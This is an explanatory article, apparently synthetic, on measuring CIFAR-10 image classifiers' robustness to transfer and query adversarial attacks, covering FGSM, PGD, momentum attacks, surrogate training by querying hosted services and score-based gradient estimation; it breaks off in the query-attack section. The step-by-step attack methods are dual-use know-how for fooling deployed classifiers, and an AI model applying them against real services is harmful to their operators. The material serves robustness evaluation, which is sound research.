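# Measuring the Robustness of CIFAR-10 Image Classifiers to Transfer and Query Attacks

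## What is measured when a classifier is attacked by someone who cannot see its weights?

An image classifier is a program that takes the colour values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, usually with a confidence score for every label. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers called weights. Researchers have known since 2013 that a small, deliberate change to a picture, often too slight for a person to notice, can make such a network give the wrong label. An attacker who has the weights can compute such a change directly. An attacker who can only use the classifier over the internet can instead build the altered picture on a different network and hope that it also fools the target (a transfer attack), or send the target many pictures and learn from the answers (a query attack).

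To measure a classifier's robustness to an attacker who cannot see its weights, researchers count its errors on a fixed set of test images under attack. The count depends heavily on how much the attacker may change each image and on what the attacker knows, so a robustness figure means little until both are stated.

### The test pictures

Most of this work uses CIFAR-10, a dataset created by Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton. It holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). There are 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing, with 1,000 test images per class. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, so a classifier receives an image as a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers.

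CIFAR-10's small images reduce the computation needed for experiments, which matters when a single attack may run the network hundreds or thousands of times per image. Its classes do not overlap, so there is little dispute about what counts as an error. There are also many earlier results to compare against. The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks defended models under a common test. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 98 of them on the leaderboard's main CIFAR-10 track and 30 for ImageNet, a dataset of much larger photographs. An ordinary undefended network on the CIFAR-10 track classifies 94.78% of the unaltered test images correctly and 0.0% under attack.

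### How much the attacker may change

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, define an adversarial example as an input that someone has designed to make a machine learning system err. For a test, the definition needs a limit on the change, or the attacker could simply paste a dog over the cat. Write x for the original image, x′ for the altered one and δ = x′ − x for the difference, a list of 3,072 numbers. Two ways of measuring the size of δ dominate:

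ℓ∞ norm: ‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|

ℓ2 norm: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ₃₀₇₂²)

The perturbation budget, ε, is the size of the largest perturbation allowed. On CIFAR-10 the usual choice is an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, with colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. On the original scale of 0 to 255, the attacker may raise or lower each of an image's 3,072 values by up to 8, about 3% of the range, and may change all of them by that much at once. For example, a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128.

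An ℓ2 budget, commonly 0.5, limits the total change instead. The attacker could use all of it on one colour value, moving that value by half its range, or spread it evenly, moving every value by about 2.3 steps. A change that uses the full 8/255 everywhere has an ℓ2 size of about 1.74, so figures under the two budgets measure robustness to different sets of changes.

Researchers use these limits for convenience. Real attackers do not have to keep within 8 steps per value, and Carlini and colleagues concede that such budgets match real threats poorly. They defend the practice by arguing that a model that fails under tiny, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. The budget must also be small enough that the correct label remains correct. At an ℓ∞ size of 0.2, more than six times the usual budget, most CIFAR-10 images become unrecognisable, and at 0.5 an attacker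 can turn any image into a plain grey square.

Attackers also differ in what they want. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier assigns any wrong label, such as labelling a cat as a dog. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier assigns a particular wrong label chosen by the attacker, such as "truck". Targeted attacks are generally harder. Robustness figures for CIFAR-10 usually refer to untargeted attacks.

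### How an attacker with the weights finds the change

Much of what black-box attackers do is based on two methods that use the weights. Both start from the loss, L(θ, x, y), which is large when a network with weights θ gives the correct label y of image x a low probability. The attacker wants to raise the loss. The gradient ∇ₓL has 3,072 entries, one for each colour value in the image, and each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases.

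Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every colour value moves by the whole budget, up or down, whichever harms the classification more. Goodfellow and colleagues explained why this works by considering a network whose score is a weighted sum of its n inputs, with weights of average size m. Pushing every input by ε in the worst direction changes that score by ε·m·n. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this is about 96 times m, even though each individual change is close to invisible. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, and if all the weights had equal size, its typical effect would be under 2 times m. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks, though not linear,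 are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen.

Where the loss surface curves, a single straight step can overshoot or head the wrong way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead and looks at the slope afresh each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))]

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π moves any colour value outside the budget back to its edge and keeps the image within the valid colour range. The attack usually starts from a random point inside the budget. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the standard method both for attacking networks and for training them to resist attacks. Its best-known CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. FGSM reduced this to 56.1%, PGD with 7 steps to 50.0% and PGD with 20 steps to 45.8%. The network was the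 same each time, so the differences between these three results come from the strength of the attack. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise against ever using FGSM as the only test.

### What the attacker knows

FGSM and PGD need the gradient ∇ₓL, which can't be computed without the weights. An attacker who can't see the weights needs either a substitute for the gradient or a search method that doesn't use gradients. Researchers usually divide attackers into four kinds.

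| Attacker | Target's weights and gradients | Target's confidence scores | Target's predicted class | What the attack works from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Yes | Yes | Yes | The target's own gradients |
| Transfer | No | No | Not needed | A surrogate model, usually trained on the same or similar data |
| Score-based | No | Yes | Yes | How the scores shift from query to query |
| Label-only | No | No | Yes | Where the predicted class flips |

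The last three are all black-box attackers, though the categories overlap slightly. For example, *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) studies a transfer attacker who first queries the target for labels on the training images, then trains the surrogate on those labels so that it imitates the target more closely.

A classifier's measured robustness depends heavily on the choice of attacker. The 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues had an accuracy of 50.0% against 7-step PGD with access to its weights. Its accuracy was 64.2% when the attacker ran the same method on a separately trained copy of the network and transferred the results. When the surrogate had the same design but no defensive training, accuracy was 86.0%, barely below the figure for unaltered images. A paper could honestly report any of these three figures as robustness at 8/255.

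A white-box attacker should always be the strongest, since anyone with the weights can also do anything the other three attackers can. In practice, black-box attacks sometimes work better, because some defences spoil the gradients without removing the adversarial examples (gradient masking). Mahmood and colleagues give this as their main reason for testing defences against black-box attackers separately.

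### Three numbers and how to convert them

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, give formulas for the two attack measures that most papers follow in substance. Take N test images xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ, a classifier C, and an attack A that turns x into A(x). Then:

clean accuracy = (number of images with C(xᵢ) = yᵢ) / N

robust accuracy = (number of images with C(A(xᵢ)) = yᵢ) / N

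attack success rate = (number of images with C(xᵢ) = yᵢ but C(A(xᵢ)) ≠ yᵢ) / (number of images with C(xᵢ) = yᵢ)

The first two divide by all the test images. The success rate of an untargeted attack divides only by those the classifier got right to begin with, because an attacker earns no credit for an image that was wrong already. If the attack leaves those images wrong, the three fit together:

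attack success rate = 1 − robust accuracy / clean accuracy

Suppose a model has 92% clean accuracy and 46% robust accuracy. It classifies 9,200 of 10,000 test images correctly, and the attack flips 4,600 of those, leaving 4,600 correct. The success rate is 1 − 46/92 = 50%. A model with 80% clean and 40% robust accuracy gives the same 50%, although it is worse on both counts, so the success rate alone does not show how accurate a model is with or without an attack.

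The success rate of a targeted attack can't be converted into the classifier's accuracy under attack. Dong and colleagues count a targeted attack as successful only if the image is classified as the chosen class, and they divide the successes by all images tested, so an image can be misclassified and still count as a failed attack. Results for query attacks also need to state the query budget, since an attacker with 100 queries per image will usually fool the classifier on fewer images than one with 10,000.

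### Why measured robustness is an upper bound

True robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every permitted change. Testing every permitted change is infeasible. With 8 steps allowed either way, each colour value has up to 17 possible settings, so a single image has up to 17³⁰⁷² permitted versions, a number with about 3,780 digits.

An attack tries only a tiny, well-chosen part of the space of allowed changes to an image. Finding an adversarial example proves that the image is vulnerable, but finding none may mean either that the image is safe or that the attack was too weak. For a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same image, measured robust accuracy can therefore be higher than the true value but never lower, and better attacks can only reduce it.

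Published evaluations have often overstated robust accuracy by a wide margin. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning, and ran it on 49 published models. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported in all but one case, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 in 8. AutoAttack has since become the standard test, but its results are also upper bounds on robust accuracy. The RobustBench entry MeanSparse scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack adapted to it, which moved it from first place to second.

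A mathematical proof can give a lower bound on robust accuracy to complement the upper bound from attacks. A small network on the same leaderboard has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and a measured one of 32.64%, so the true value lies between those two figures. But its clean accuracy is only 44.73%, and no comparably tight proof is available for the most accurate models.

Carlini and colleagues recommend combining attacks image by image, counting an image as robust only if it survives every attack. Each attack alone gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, but reporting the lowest of these bounds can still overstate robustness, because different attacks may break different images. Suppose two attacks each break 30 images out of 100, with no overlap. Each alone gives 70% robust accuracy, but an attacker who can try both breaks 60 images, so robust accuracy is at most 40%.

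How much combining attacks changes the measured accuracy depends on the model. Croce and Hein ran the four AutoAttack components on the network of Mądry and colleagues and measured accuracies of 44.75%, 44.28%, 44.75% and 53.10% separately, and 44.04% together. For a "k-winners-take-all" network, whose design interferes with gradients, the accuracies were 39.99%, 32.34%, 79.28% and 20.44% separately, and 18.50% together. The network's clean accuracy is also 79.28%, so one white-box attack caused no additional errors. The lowest accuracy from a single attack came from Square Attack, the only component that uses confidence scores alone, without gradients. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still follows this practice, reporting the worst case for each image over several attacks alongside AutoAttack.

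### Sampling error

A test set is a sample, and a different sample would give a slightly different score. For a measured accuracy p on n images, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

The margin of error is widest near p = 50%, where it is about 3 points either way on 1,000 images and 1 point on 10,000. Small samples are common with query attacks because the attacks take so many queries. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues wrote that it was not unusual for an attack to need more than 100,000 queries. At 100,000 queries per image, the full CIFAR-10 test set would take a billion.

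If two models are tested on separate samples of 1,000 images, sampling error could plausibly explain a difference of up to about 4.4 points. Testing both on the same images reduces this margin, because only the images on which they disagree affect the difference. If they disagree on one image in ten, the margin of error on the difference over 10,000 images is about 0.6 points. Ninth and tenth place on RobustBench are 0.42 points apart, which is a weak basis for ranking them. These margins don't include the error from a weak attack, which adding more images does not reduce.

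### The families of defence

Dong and colleagues sort defences into five overlapping families, and Bunzel adds detection. Adversarial training, the most studied, trains the network on adversarial examples made against it as it learns. Input transformations clean up an image, for example by compressing or denoising it, before the classifier sees it. Randomised defences add chance to the input, the model or the output at test time, so repeated queries may get different answers. Ensembles combine the predictions of several networks, in the hope that one altered image will not fool most of them. Certified defences come with a proof that no change within a given budget can alter the prediction on a particular image. Detectors try to recognise and reject adversarial inputs, and one type, stateful detection, records past queries and flags those that look like successive steps of one attack.

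## How do transfer attacks work, and what decides whether they succeed?

A transfer attacker cannot compute the target's gradient, so they use another network's gradient and rely on the two networks making similar mistakes. The attack takes three steps:

1. Obtain a surrogate model, meaning a network for the same task whose weights the attacker has. For CIFAR-10, the attacker can download one or train one on the public training images.
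2. Run PGD on the surrogate. The update rule is the usual one, but the gradient comes from the surrogate's weights, θₛ.
3. Save the altered image as a file and submit it to the target.

A transfer attack needs only one submission per image, so a limit on queries does not stop it. Saving the image file rounds every colour value to a whole number, which can undo part of a finely tuned change. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) review more than a hundred transfer attacks in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* and point out that several studies test unrounded images.

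An attack is also more likely to transfer if it keeps perturbing the image after the surrogate first misclassifies it. The target's boundary between "cat" and "dog" differs slightly from the surrogate's, so if a cat image only just fools the surrogate, the target may still classify it correctly. For this reason, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, use the whole perturbation budget to make the surrogate as confident as possible in its mistake.

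### Overfitting and momentum

An attack that fools the surrogate more often than another can still transfer less well. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) attacked ImageNet networks with a budget of 16/255, using Inception v3 as the surrogate and its successor, Inception v4, as one of the targets. The one-step method FGSM fooled Inception v3 on 72.3% of images and Inception v4 on 28.2%. Ten small steps (PGD without the random start) fooled Inception v3 on every image but Inception v4 on only 22.8%.

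Attacks that take many small steps can transfer poorly, and one explanation is that they overfit to the surrogate. The steps can reach a local maximum of the surrogate's loss that other networks do not share, much as a model can memorise its training data. Here the surrogate corresponds to the training data and the target to the test data.

Their remedy, the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM, or MIM), keeps a running total of past gradients and moves in the direction of that total:

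gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓL(θₛ, xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(θₛ, xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The accumulated gradient starts at g₀ = 0. Each new gradient is divided by its ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, so that one step with a large gradient doesn't dominate the total. The decay factor μ sets how much of the previous total carries over to the next step. At μ = 0 the method is plain iteration, and at μ = 1 it adds up all the normalized gradients so far. Taking T steps of size α = ε/T keeps the total change to the image within the budget ε.

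Suppose the scaled gradient for one colour value is +3, −1, +3 and −1 over four steps. Plain iteration moves that value up, down, up and down, which returns it to where it began. With μ = 1, the running totals are 3, 2, 5 and 4, so MI-FGSM moves it up four times.

MI-FGSM with ten steps raised the success rate on Inception v4 to 48.8% and still fooled the surrogate every time. Transfer worked best with μ near 1. Dong, Liao and colleagues confirmed that successive updates pointed in more similar directions than under plain iteration, which they think helps the attack escape peaks specific to the surrogate. They also suggest that steadier steps add up to a larger total ℓ2 change, which may help by itself. Their experiments do not distinguish between these explanations. On CIFAR-10, Mahmood and colleagues compared six ways of generating the altered images on a surrogate and found MIM the most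 effective against an undefended target.

### Other remedies for overfitting

Later attacks vary the image, the objective or the surrogate, usually with MI-FGSM underneath.

Input diversity (DIM) randomly resizes and pads the image before each gradient computation. The surrogate receives a slightly different image at every step, so the attack cannot depend on the exact size and position of the object.

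The translation-invariant method (TIM) optimizes a single perturbation to work on many shifted copies of the image. Computing a gradient for every shift would be slow, so TIM computes one gradient and blurs it with a Gaussian kernel, which has nearly the same effect. The method is meant to keep the attack from depending on the exact image regions the surrogate uses, because the target may use different ones, especially if it is defended.

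Feature attacks target a network's intermediate layers, which turn an image into features such as textures and parts of objects. Different networks are thought to share these features more than they share the final steps of classification. The feature importance-aware attack (FIA) averages gradients over randomly masked copies of the image to estimate which features support the correct label, then suppresses those features.

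Ensemble attacks use several surrogates at once, on the reasoning that a change that fools all of them probably exploits a common weakness. Dong, Liao and colleagues average the networks' logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities:

l(x) = w₁l₁(x) + w₂l₂(x) + … + w_K l_K(x), where the weights w add up to 1

They then run MI-FGSM on the loss computed from l(x). On ImageNet, three surrogates combined this way fooled a fourth network, Inception v3, on 87.9% of images, compared with 69.8% for the best of the three alone. Averaging the probabilities instead gave 83.3%, and averaging the losses gave 81.9%.

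Wang and colleagues ran these attacks under the same settings, using 1,000 ImageNet images, a budget of 16/255 and ten steps. The surrogate was a ResNet-50 unless the method required otherwise. The table gives percentage success rates on three targets. VGG-16 is a convolutional network like ResNet-50. ViT is a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and learns how they relate.

| Attack | VGG-16 | ViT | Adversarially trained network |
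|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 54.6 | 11.9 | 40.0 |
| Plain iteration | 36.5 | 7.5 | 39.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 57.9 | 14.5 | 40.6 |
| Input diversity (DIM) | 71.0 | 27.5 | 41.4 |
| Translation invariance (TIM) | 57.9 | 15.3 | 41.7 |
| Feature attack (FIA) | 71.2 | 12.6 | 41.1 |
| Ensemble of four convolutional surrogates | (a surrogate) | 32.2 | 43.4 |

Input diversity and the ensemble roughly doubled MI-FGSM's success on the transformer, while FIA helped only on the convolutional network. TIM looks useless here but did better on some other defences. Against DiffPure, which cleans images with a generative model before classifying them, TIM had a success rate of 32.3%, compared with 13.3% for MI-FGSM.

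In the last column, Wang and colleagues count every misclassified image as a success, including those the target would have misclassified without an attack. The success rate barely changes from the weakest attack to the strongest, so most of the 40% is probably the network's ordinary error.

### Why adversarial examples transfer

Researchers give three main explanations, which are compatible with one another.

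The most precise concerns aligned gradients. For a small change δ, the target's loss rises by about δ · ∇ₓLₜ, where Lₜ is the target's loss. With an ℓ2 budget of ε, the best single step on the surrogate follows the surrogate's gradient for a distance ε. The effect on the target is then

increase in the target's loss ≈ ε · ‖∇ₓLₜ‖₂ · cos φ

where φ is the angle between the two networks' gradients. A white-box attacker has cos φ = 1, so cos φ is the fraction of the white-box effect that survives the transfer. Even a small fraction is useful. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given gradient, so a surrogate with a cosine of 0.2 does about ten times as much damage as random noise of the same size.

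Demontis and colleagues identify both quantities in this formula, the size of the target's gradient and the alignment, as factors in transfer, along with the variability of the surrogate's loss surface. They tested classifiers from logistic regression to neural networks on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces, but not on CIFAR-10. Attacks from better-aligned surrogates transferred better, and targets with larger gradients were easier to fool.

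Alignment also fades during an attack. According to *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023), the surrogate's and the target's gradients can drift further apart with each step after the first few, which would explain why plain iteration transfers so badly. The attack proposed there mixes the altered image's intermediate features with those of the original to limit the drift. In the tests of Wang and colleagues it averaged about 63%, against 38% for MI-FGSM. (These averages cover 13 models, one of them the surrogate itself.)

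The shared-features explanation for why separately trained networks have similar gradients is that networks trained on the same task learn to rely on many of the same patterns, so damaging one of those patterns harms them all. The evidence for it here is indirect. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) cites a 2017 finding by Florian Tramèr and colleagues that transferable adversarial examples can fill a connected region of about 25 dimensions. The more dimensions these regions have, the more likely two networks' regions are to overlap. The table also fits this explanation, since attacks built on a convolutional network transfer much better to another convolutional network than to a transformer. But networks of similar design could have similar gradients for other reasons.

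The smoothness explanation concerns only the surrogate. When the surrogate's loss surface is smooth, the gradient at a point reflects the broader trend, which the target is more likely to share, rather than local bumps that the target does not have. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, studied local smoothness on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and improved transfer on both by using a gradient that fluctuates less. The two best gradient-based attacks in the 2026 review, MEF and PGN, averaged 77.5% and 70.6% respectively. Both search for flat peaks of the loss, where a small move in any direction changes the loss little.

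*Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (2023) tests a change to the surrogate rather than to the attack, fine-tuning the surrogate to agree with a second, independently trained network. The surrogate's loss surface became flatter and its gradients smaller on clean, noisy and attacked images, and PGD examples built on it transferred better. This is weaker evidence that smoothness helps transfer than it seems, because learning to agree with another network may also make the surrogate's features less idiosyncratic, which could itself improve transfer.

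### Two ways to get a surrogate

The simplest way to train a surrogate is to use the original training images and labels. The attacker needs no contact with the target, but the surrogate learns nothing about that target in particular.

The alternative is to have the target label the data. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed that this works even without the training set or any confidence scores. Their attacker proceeds as follows:

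1. Collect a small set of suitable images, for example ten of each digit.
2. Ask the target for the label of each image.
3. Train a surrogate on these answers.
4. From every image x, create a new one, x + λ · sign(∇ₓFₖ(x)), where Fₖ is the surrogate's score for the label k that the target gave and λ is a step size.
5. Return to step 2 with the enlarged set, and repeat for several rounds.

Step 4 moves each image in the direction in which the surrogate's output changes fastest. The target's labels for the new images then help locate its class boundaries. Using random images instead did not work, presumably because they look nothing like real inputs.

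Papernot and colleagues tried this on a digit classifier hosted by the company MetaMind, whose design they did not know. Starting from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad, they built a training set of 6,400 images in six rounds. The surrogate classified only 67.0% of the standard test digits correctly, yet 78.72% of the adversarial examples built on it fooled the target. Starting from 150 real test digits raised this to 84.24%. Classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of adversarial examples after only 800 queries each. The attacker makes these queries only once, and can then use the finished surrogate to attack any number of images.

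The success rates do not carry over to CIFAR-10, because the perturbation budget was 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than nine times the usual 8/255, and digits remain readable under changes that would make a small photograph unrecognizable. The experiments do show that an inaccurate surrogate can still be useful. On traffic signs, adversarial examples from a surrogate with 60.12% accuracy transferred about as well as, or better than, those from two surrogates with 71.42% accuracy.

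Mahmood and colleagues combined the two approaches for CIFAR-10. Their attacker has between 1% and 100% of the training images, relabels them by querying the target, and also generates synthetic images. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, describes this as an enhanced version of Papernot's attack and reports that it works on CIFAR-10 against undefended networks and various defences.

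Training on the target's labels makes the surrogate more like the target because those labels include the target's mistakes. If the target calls a certain cat a dog, the surrogate learns "dog" instead of the original label, "cat". The labels also reflect all of the target's processing, including any defence that alters images before classification. An undefended CIFAR-10 network usually classifies nearly all its training images correctly, so relabelling them changes few labels, and most of the new information comes from the synthetic images. A target that rejects suspicious images gives the attacker less to train on, which is one reason some detectors did comparatively well in the tests by Mahmood and colleagues.

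### Claimed gains under equal settings

Papers that introduce a transfer attack nearly always report that it beats earlier ones. When Wang and colleagues reran the attacks themselves, many of these improvements disappeared. VMI-FGSM, one of their reference points, corrects each momentum step with the gradients at neighbouring points and averaged 52.7%. Ten of the 21 gradient-based attacks listed after it scored lower, including AI-FGTM, which scored 36.3%, below even MI-FGSM. Among attacks that transform the image, a version of input diversity that averages over several resizing factors reached 68.1%, and seven of the 15 attacks listed after it scored lower.

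They put this down to badly chosen comparisons. Some papers left out strong earlier attacks of the same type. Others compared image transformations with gradient-based methods, which tend to be weaker and which an attacker can combine with transformations anyway. Comparisons can also be misleading when networks share a name, since the newer downloadable weights for ResNet networks were trained with stronger data augmentation and are harder to fool.

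Some gains are real and large. The best attack in the review, OPS, had an average success rate of 91.2% and fooled the vision transformer on 90.6% of images, compared with 14.5% for MI-FGSM. All attacks used the same images, perturbation budget and number of steps, but not the same amount of computation. Many of the leading attacks evaluate the gradient on many altered copies of the image at each step, and Wang and colleagues ask future papers to report that extra computation. Targeted attacks remain much harder to transfer. Even with 300 steps, all but one of those tested produced the chosen class on fewer than 1% of images when the target model was adversarially trained.

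### Matching the surrogate to the target's defence

All of those results are for ImageNet, and nearly all come from undefended surrogates. The largest comparison that includes CIFAR-10 is by Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026, first released in November 2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*. They gathered 98 undefended and 92 defended networks, the defended ones from RobustBench. They dropped nine that did not run with every attack and set aside 18 as surrogates, leaving 12 undefended and 66 defended targets on CIFAR-10, and 68 undefended and 17 defended targets on ImageNet. They ran nine attacks with budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, using undefended surrogates and three defended ones: the weakest, the median and the strongest under white-box AutoAttack.

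The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the targets lost, averaged over the nine attacks.

| Targets | Undefended surrogate | Weakest defended | Median defended | Strongest defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 71.43 | 14.72 | 20.85 | 22.23 |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 2.54 | 7.15 | 9.00 | 8.27 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 33.21 | 5.36 | 8.16 | 7.75 |
| ImageNet, defended | 1.70 | 3.41 | 4.22 | 4.38 |

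On both datasets, attacks did more damage when surrogate and target were both defended or both undefended. The averages understate this effect because they include some very weak attacks. The best attack on defended CIFAR-10 targets was VNI-FGSM, a relative of VMI-FGSM. It lowered their accuracy by 3.40 percentage points with an undefended surrogate and by 17.19 with the median defended one. No attack from an undefended surrogate lowered it by more than 4.61 points. A tester who used only undefended surrogates would therefore have estimated these networks' average accuracy under attack at about 83%, whereas a defended surrogate lowers it to about 71%. The 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues also lost far more accuracy to attacks from a copy of itself than to attacks from an undefended surrogate.

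Whether the surrogate is defended seems to matter more than how strong the defence is. Fenaux and colleagues tested another ten defended CIFAR-10 surrogates, ranging from the least to the most robust, and found correlations between robustness and transfer of −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the attack. They conclude that robustness is not a significant factor. With only ten surrogates, though, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.63 in magnitude to be statistically significant, so a moderate effect remains possible.

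These results also suggest that a smooth loss surface isn't enough to make a network a good surrogate. Adversarially trained networks tend to have smoother loss surfaces than ordinary ones, but they were far worse surrogates against undefended targets. The surrogate apparently also has to rely on the same features as the target.

The ranking of attacks also changes with the dataset. In transfers between undefended CIFAR-10 networks, AutoAttack lowered the targets' accuracy by 90.59 points, although it was not designed to transfer. This was a larger drop than seven of the eight specialised attacks achieved, including OPS at 81.61. On ImageNet, AutoAttack lowered accuracy by 27.01 points and OPS by 43.74. The attacks did not all use the same surrogates, so small gaps mean little, but an attack's lead on ImageNet is poor evidence that it will lead on CIFAR-10.

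Fenaux and colleagues argue from their results that a defender loses security by disclosing whether a model is defended, but the loss they measured is small. They compared a game in which the attacker knows whether the model is defended with one in which neither side knows the other's choice. If the attacker can choose freely among the nine attacks, disclosure makes no difference on CIFAR-10 and gives the attacker 0.18 points on ImageNet, because a sensible attacker would use a defended surrogate most or all of the time anyway. An attacker limited to one particular attack gains at most 1.04 points from disclosure. The choice of surrogate affects the attack's success far more than disclosure does.

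### Estimating the risk from unknown surrogates

A defender cannot know which surrogate an attacker will use, and cannot test them all. Cox and Bunzel propose testing with a small set that includes surrogates both similar and dissimilar to the target. They measure similarity by centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA takes two networks' internal activations on the same images, compares which images have similar activations in each network, and scores the match from 0 to 1.

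They suggest using at least three surrogates, and preferably five or more, with at least one similarity score above about 0.55 and one below about 0.35. The similar surrogates should reveal the weaknesses that transfer most easily, and the dissimilar ones should reveal weaknesses that the first group misses. A regression would then estimate overall risk from the measured success rates.

Cox and Bunzel report no experiments and do not specify the regression, so the accuracy of such estimates is still unknown. The thresholds may also be hard to meet because, they say, most convolutional networks score between 0.32 and 0.57 against one another, which leaves few candidates with high or low enough scores. The proposal does not require any surrogate to share the target's type of defence. The CIFAR-10 evidence suggests that a set without a defended surrogate could badly underestimate the risk to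 a defended model, whatever its CKA scores.

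## How do query attacks work, and how many queries do they need?

A query attacker can use the target's outputs to check whether a change to an image is working, while a transfer attacker has to rely on the surrogate resembling the target. But checking this way takes many queries, and the attacker may have to pay for each one, wait for it, or risk detection after too many.

The number of queries an attack needs depends mostly on what the target returns. Confidence scores shift a little with almost any change to the image, so nearly every query is informative. If the target returns only a label, that label stays "cat" until the image crosses into another class, so most queries near the original image reveal nothing. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) puts the number at dozens of queries per image for the strongest score-based attacks and thousands for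 label-only attacks, although individual images can take far more.

### Estimating a gradient from scores

Score-based attackers usually try to lower the margin between the correct label y and its strongest rival:

f(x) = p_y(x) − max over k ≠ y of p_k(x)

Here p_k(x) is the target's score for label k. If a cat image scores 0.80 for "cat" and 0.12 for "dog", its next-highest label, the margin is 0.68. Once the margin is negative, the classifier gives a wrong label and the attack succeeds.

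The gradient of f would show how to lower it fastest. An attacker without the weights can measure the gradient one colour value at a time, by nudging value i up and down by a small amount h:

∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

where eᵢ is a list with 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. Two queries for each of 3,072 values make 6,144 queries for one gradient. A budget of 10,000 queries therefore pays for one FGSM step, and PGD with 20 steps would take 122,880. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size on ImageNet, a single gradient would take 301,056 queries.

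ZOO, a 2017 attack named after zeroth-order optimization (optimization without gradients), measures slopes this way. It updates a small random batch of colour values at a time instead of estimating the whole gradient first, so each update needs fewer queries.

Two attacks from 2018, NES (natural evolution strategies) and SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), change all the values at once. They choose n random directions u₁, …, uₙ, each a list of 3,072 random numbers, and compute

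ĝ = (1/n) · Σ { [f(x + μuᵢ) − f(x − μuᵢ)] / 2μ } · uᵢ

NES draws the numbers in each uᵢ from a normal distribution, while SPSA uses only +1 and −1. The fraction in braces is the slope of the margin along uᵢ. Directions in which the margin rises steeply get a large positive weight, and those in which it falls get a negative weight, so the weighted average approaches the true gradient as n grows. The attacker then takes an ordinary PGD step against ĝ to lower f. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) gives a common variant that compares each f(x + μuᵢ) with f(x) and so needs only n + 1 queries.

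A step with 50 pairs of queries uses 100 queries, so a budget of 10,000 allows 100 steps. The resulting gradient estimates are rough. For normally distributed directions, the cosine between the estimate ĝ and the true gradient is about 1/√(1 + 3,071/n), which gives the following choices.

| Measurements per step | Queries per step | Full steps in 10,000 queries | Cosine with the true gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
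| 10 random directions | 20 | 500 | 0.06 |
| 50 random directions | 100 | 100 | 0.13 |
| 200 random directions | 400 | 25 | 0.25 |
| All 3,072 values, one at a time | 6,144 | 1 | 1.00 |

A gradient estimate with a cosine of 0.13 is still useful for PGD, which uses only the sign of each entry under an ℓ∞ budget. If the gradient's entries are roughly normally distributed, 50 pairs of queries give the right sign for about 54% of the colour values, and a step then has about 13% of the effect of a white-box step of the same size. Using the same 100 queries to test 50 colour values one at a time would give 50 correct signs and no information about the other 3,022, for about 1.6% of the white-box effect.

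Quadrupling the number of queries per step only roughly doubles the cosine similarity between the estimated and true gradients, so attackers tend to take many steps using rough estimates rather than a few using accurate ones. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a comparison of 59 black-box attacks, runs NES with only 15 directions per step.

The probe size μ also matters. Javeri and colleagues note that the attacker in effect sees a smoothed version of the margin, averaged over nearby images. A large μ blurs details that the attack needs, while a very small μ produces score changes that can disappear when a service rounds its scores.

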